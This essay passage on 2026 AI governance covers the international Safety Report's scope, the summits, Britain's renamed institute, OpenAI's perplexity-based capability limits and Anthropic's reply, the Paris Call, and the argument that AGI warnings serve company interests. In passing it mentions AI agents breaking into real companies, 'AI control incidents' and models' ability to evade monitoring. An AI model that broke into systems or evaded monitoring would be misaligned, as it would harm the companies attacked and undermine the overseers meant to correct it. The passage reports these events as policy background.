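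The definition also explains some omissions better than others. Bias doesn't depend on frontier capabilities, since even a simple program that scores job applicants can discriminate. Electricity use and disputes over training data, however, tend to grow as companies build larger models. Leaving those issues to other bodies makes sense as a division of labour, but it is harder to argue that they have little to do with the frontier.

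The narrower scope lets the experts concentrate on questions that few other public bodies are equipped to answer. The same edition added more specific scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. But a minister can no longer use one document to compare the evidence on discrimination with the evidence on biological weapons. If Kasirzadeh is right that present harms compound until institutions fail, somebody has to study them together, and two panels with different remits are less likely to do so. Kasirzadeh and Kapoor were among the report's writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so a shared view of superintelligence within the team can't explain the change.

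### Four summits and a renamed institute

The summits changed in the opposite direction. The first was about the safety of frontier AI, and each later host added subjects that had more to do with using AI than with preventing catastrophe.

| Summit | Main subjects | Bodies and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier, with wider social effects | The Safety Report, and British and American safety institutes |
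| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments by companies, and a plan for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusion, sustainability and AI in the public interest | A foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental impact |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Skills, access to computing and economic development, with safety as one of seven themes | A voluntary charter on spreading access to AI |

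In a foreword to the second Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data. This is a reasonable priority for a government whose citizens may miss AI's benefits altogether. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

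Concern about present harms such as bias competes with economic promotion at least as much as it competes with concern about extinction. After catastrophic risk lost its place on the agenda, the Paris summit gave the environment and working conditions more room than Bletchley had, but much of the space went to investment. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion for AI in France, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

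American policy moved the same way. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that President Biden's executive order mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Comparing the strength of the duties makes a better argument than counting topics. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and within months his administration had renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The duties on large models disappeared, and protections against discrimination didn't grow in their place. The new administration disliked both kinds of rule, so this isn't a clean test of the distraction argument.

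Britain's AI Security Institute had four names in less than two years. In April 2023 ministers gave an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to help the country build and adopt such models safely. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The first large grant was therefore made under a name that described existing products, and the later names did not cause it.

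When the government last renamed the institute, it also changed its remit. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms just as bias is. O'Sullivan describes the institute's mandate as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. That description omits the crime team, and the attacks of 2026 have made some of the other risks much less hypothetical.

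Ministers announced the new name three days after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain's government had complained that the declaration did not adequately address national security. The same ministerial aims probably led to both the refusal and the new name, so neither is good evidence that the name changed the institute's work. The institute provides part of the secretariat for the Safety Report, which dropped bias a year later. No public evidence shows that the institute influenced that decision, and Bengio's team says the writers had full discretion over the content.

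### Limits and pledges in late 2026

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They presented human control as a reason both to limit AI and to keep building it.

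Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment on the essay in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes a little too far, because a limit that can move is still a limit if someone other than the company decides when to move it, but OpenAI has not yet said who that would be.

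The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the fragment of text that actually comes next, its loss over *N* fragments is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Lower is better.

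Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Algorithms that improve prediction also lower the loss, so a limit on loss would catch gains that a compute threshold misses. But the quantity that OpenAI wants to limit is hard to express as perplexity. Even weak language models predict the next fragment of text better than people do, so a "superhuman" threshold based on a human score would fall far below today's chatbots.

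Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He wants to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, from happening without human oversight. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

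His figures, as reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), illustrate the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A cap on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were also roughly equal, and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's scale resembles Epoch's index, that difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

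Kaplan also objects that a company could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. He adds that if companies could not improve pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

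Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that ratio held for Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, capability would still rise by roughly 5 to 10 points a year under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies. Under a cap they would move money and staff into whatever remained unrestricted, so progress could be faster than this estimate.

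Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely depending on the method used, and a company that exceeded a limit would have an incentive to prefer the lowest estimate. Both proposals address a future system by measuring current models, so the future-system framing can produce rules that apply now if people agree on a numerical limit.

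The Paris Call of 9 November has no such number either. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave an early list of six states and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

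The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want to share alerts about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents". The French group CeSIA said the declaration was weak, which is fair because it sets no common risk limits or deadlines. The commitment on internal use is still useful because several laws don't cover internal use.

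France also hosted the February 2025 summit, whose text was about inclusion and sustainability. The later Paris text deals with weapons, cyberattacks, growing autonomy and loss of control, and doesn't mention discrimination, copyright or energy use. The problem itself had changed in the 21 months between them, because AI agents had broken into real companies. The later text's reference to control incidents suggests that the signatories had these break-ins in mind. New events are a simpler explanation for the change than a new choice of words, though the later meeting was also smaller and more specialised.

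Other governments want to go further than the Call. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain intends to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks by late 2027, backed by independent oversight. Such oversight would provide the checker that OpenAI's proposal lacks. A body answerable to almost every government would also struggle to ignore access and inequality, which many of its members care about more than superintelligence.

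### The argument from company interest

Two of the year's most prominent proposals for limiting future AI came from companies building it. Some critics see this as a reason to distrust the whole future-system framing. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made this argument in 2025.

The argument begins with the claim that AGI is close and that if one company doesn't build it, another will. This makes the companies' course look inevitable and gives governments that believe it an excuse not to regulate the systems already affecting their citizens. The promised reward is so large that it can be used to justify almost any present harm. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. Finally, if AGI will transform every field, the people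 who build it start to look like experts on all of them, more so than the nurses, parents and workers who know how a particular system performs.

AI Now argues that warnings of extinction, much like promises of abundance, make AI look all-powerful and support an arms race in which America must stay ahead of China. O'Sullivan thinks this talk presents AI's builders as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. He calls the result "neither accidental nor benign".

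Some of the evidence fits AI Now's argument. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for international oversight of superintelligence but warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. A company that sells chatbots would benefit if regulators concentrated on something it didn't yet sell. AI Now can also point to a precedent. In the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative that promised general advances in AI and failed by its own standards.

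The precedent shows that governments can pay for exaggerated promises, but not that the present promises are exaggerated. AI Now wrote in 2025 that talk of AGI masks "the shallowness of today's AI models", a charge that the proofs and day-long programming work of 2026 have refuted. The rest of its argument still holds, because the owners of a powerful technology can also use its prospects to avoid scrutiny.

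A company might repeat a warning because it benefits from it, but the warning could still be true and needs to be judged on the evidence. O'Sullivan's claim about motives would require evidence of what executives intended, which his examples of public statements can't provide. His argument is also a poor fit for some people who fear superintelligence. MIRI, for example, denies that AGI is inevitable and wants governments to stop companies from building it.

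Many of those people have no product to sell. The second Safety Report lists no writers who work for a leading AI developer, and its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. This is good evidence that the concern didn't start as marketing, though it doesn't prove independence, since several research groups in this field depend on donors who were already worried about catastrophe. Some of the report's other contributors, including Narayanan, are well-known critics of such worries, so taking part doesn't imply agreement.

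Companies have also fought rules aimed at future systems. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz became major backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier models. This opposition is evidence against the view that warnings about future AI are meant to produce rules that protect large companies from competition.

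But this counter-evidence applies to only one version of the argument. AI Now mainly objects that companies benefit from talk about superintelligence, and a company can benefit from it while spending money to defeat any binding rule on the technology. In November 2026, Brockman put his name to a proposal for shared limits with no enforcement. The spending and the proposal are compatible with AI Now's view, but also with a sincere belief that state laws are the wrong instrument.

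### What lobbying and funding records could show

The competing explanations predict different behaviour, so better records could separate them.

| Explanation | Binding rules on future systems | Rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of AGI is a diversion | Support while the rules are distant, opposition once they would bind | Strong opposition |
| Large companies want protection from rivals | Support for costly licences that small rivals can't afford | Support where compliance is expensive for rivals |
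| Companies dislike costs of any kind | Opposition | Opposition |
| Companies sincerely fear catastrophe | Support even at a cost to themselves | No clear prediction |

Public filings aren't detailed enough to choose between these theories. In the United States, companies disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but they don't have to disclose their position or spending on each bill. Researchers would need to add positions from letters to legislators, proposed amendments and records of meetings. They could then check whether a company that asks for rules on superintelligence works hardest against rules on privacy, copyright or chatbots for children. Timing would be especially informative, because the diversion theory predicts that a company will support a threshold while its models are far below it and oppose it as its next model nears it.

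Companies also differ, so averages for the whole industry could mislead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI rules, which put it on the opposite side from the backers of Leading the Future. The donation was expensive, but Anthropic might also gain if voters and customers come to see it as the responsible company. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Outside auditors could check such a claim against records of computing use, which would show how much work stopped and for how long.

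Economists could test whether warnings attract investment by comparing what investors did in the days after prominent warnings with what they did after product launches, since both often happen in the same month. To test whether talk of AGI takes money from work on present harms, they would need several years of budgets and staff numbers for safety institutes and for data protection, labour and consumer agencies. Growth at the safety institutes would be evidence of this only if the other agencies shrank, or grew more slowly than officials had planned before the subject of AGI came up.

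Motives are the hardest part to establish. Internal documents released in lawsuits showed that tobacco companies had privately accepted dangers they denied in public. Comparable evidence about AI companies would be memos in which executives describe catastrophic risk as a way to delay other rules, or privately doubt the dangers they advertise. Memos in which they express the same fears as in the public essays would be strong evidence against O'Sullivan's account of the executives' motives, though AI Now could still argue that sincere fear has been good for business.
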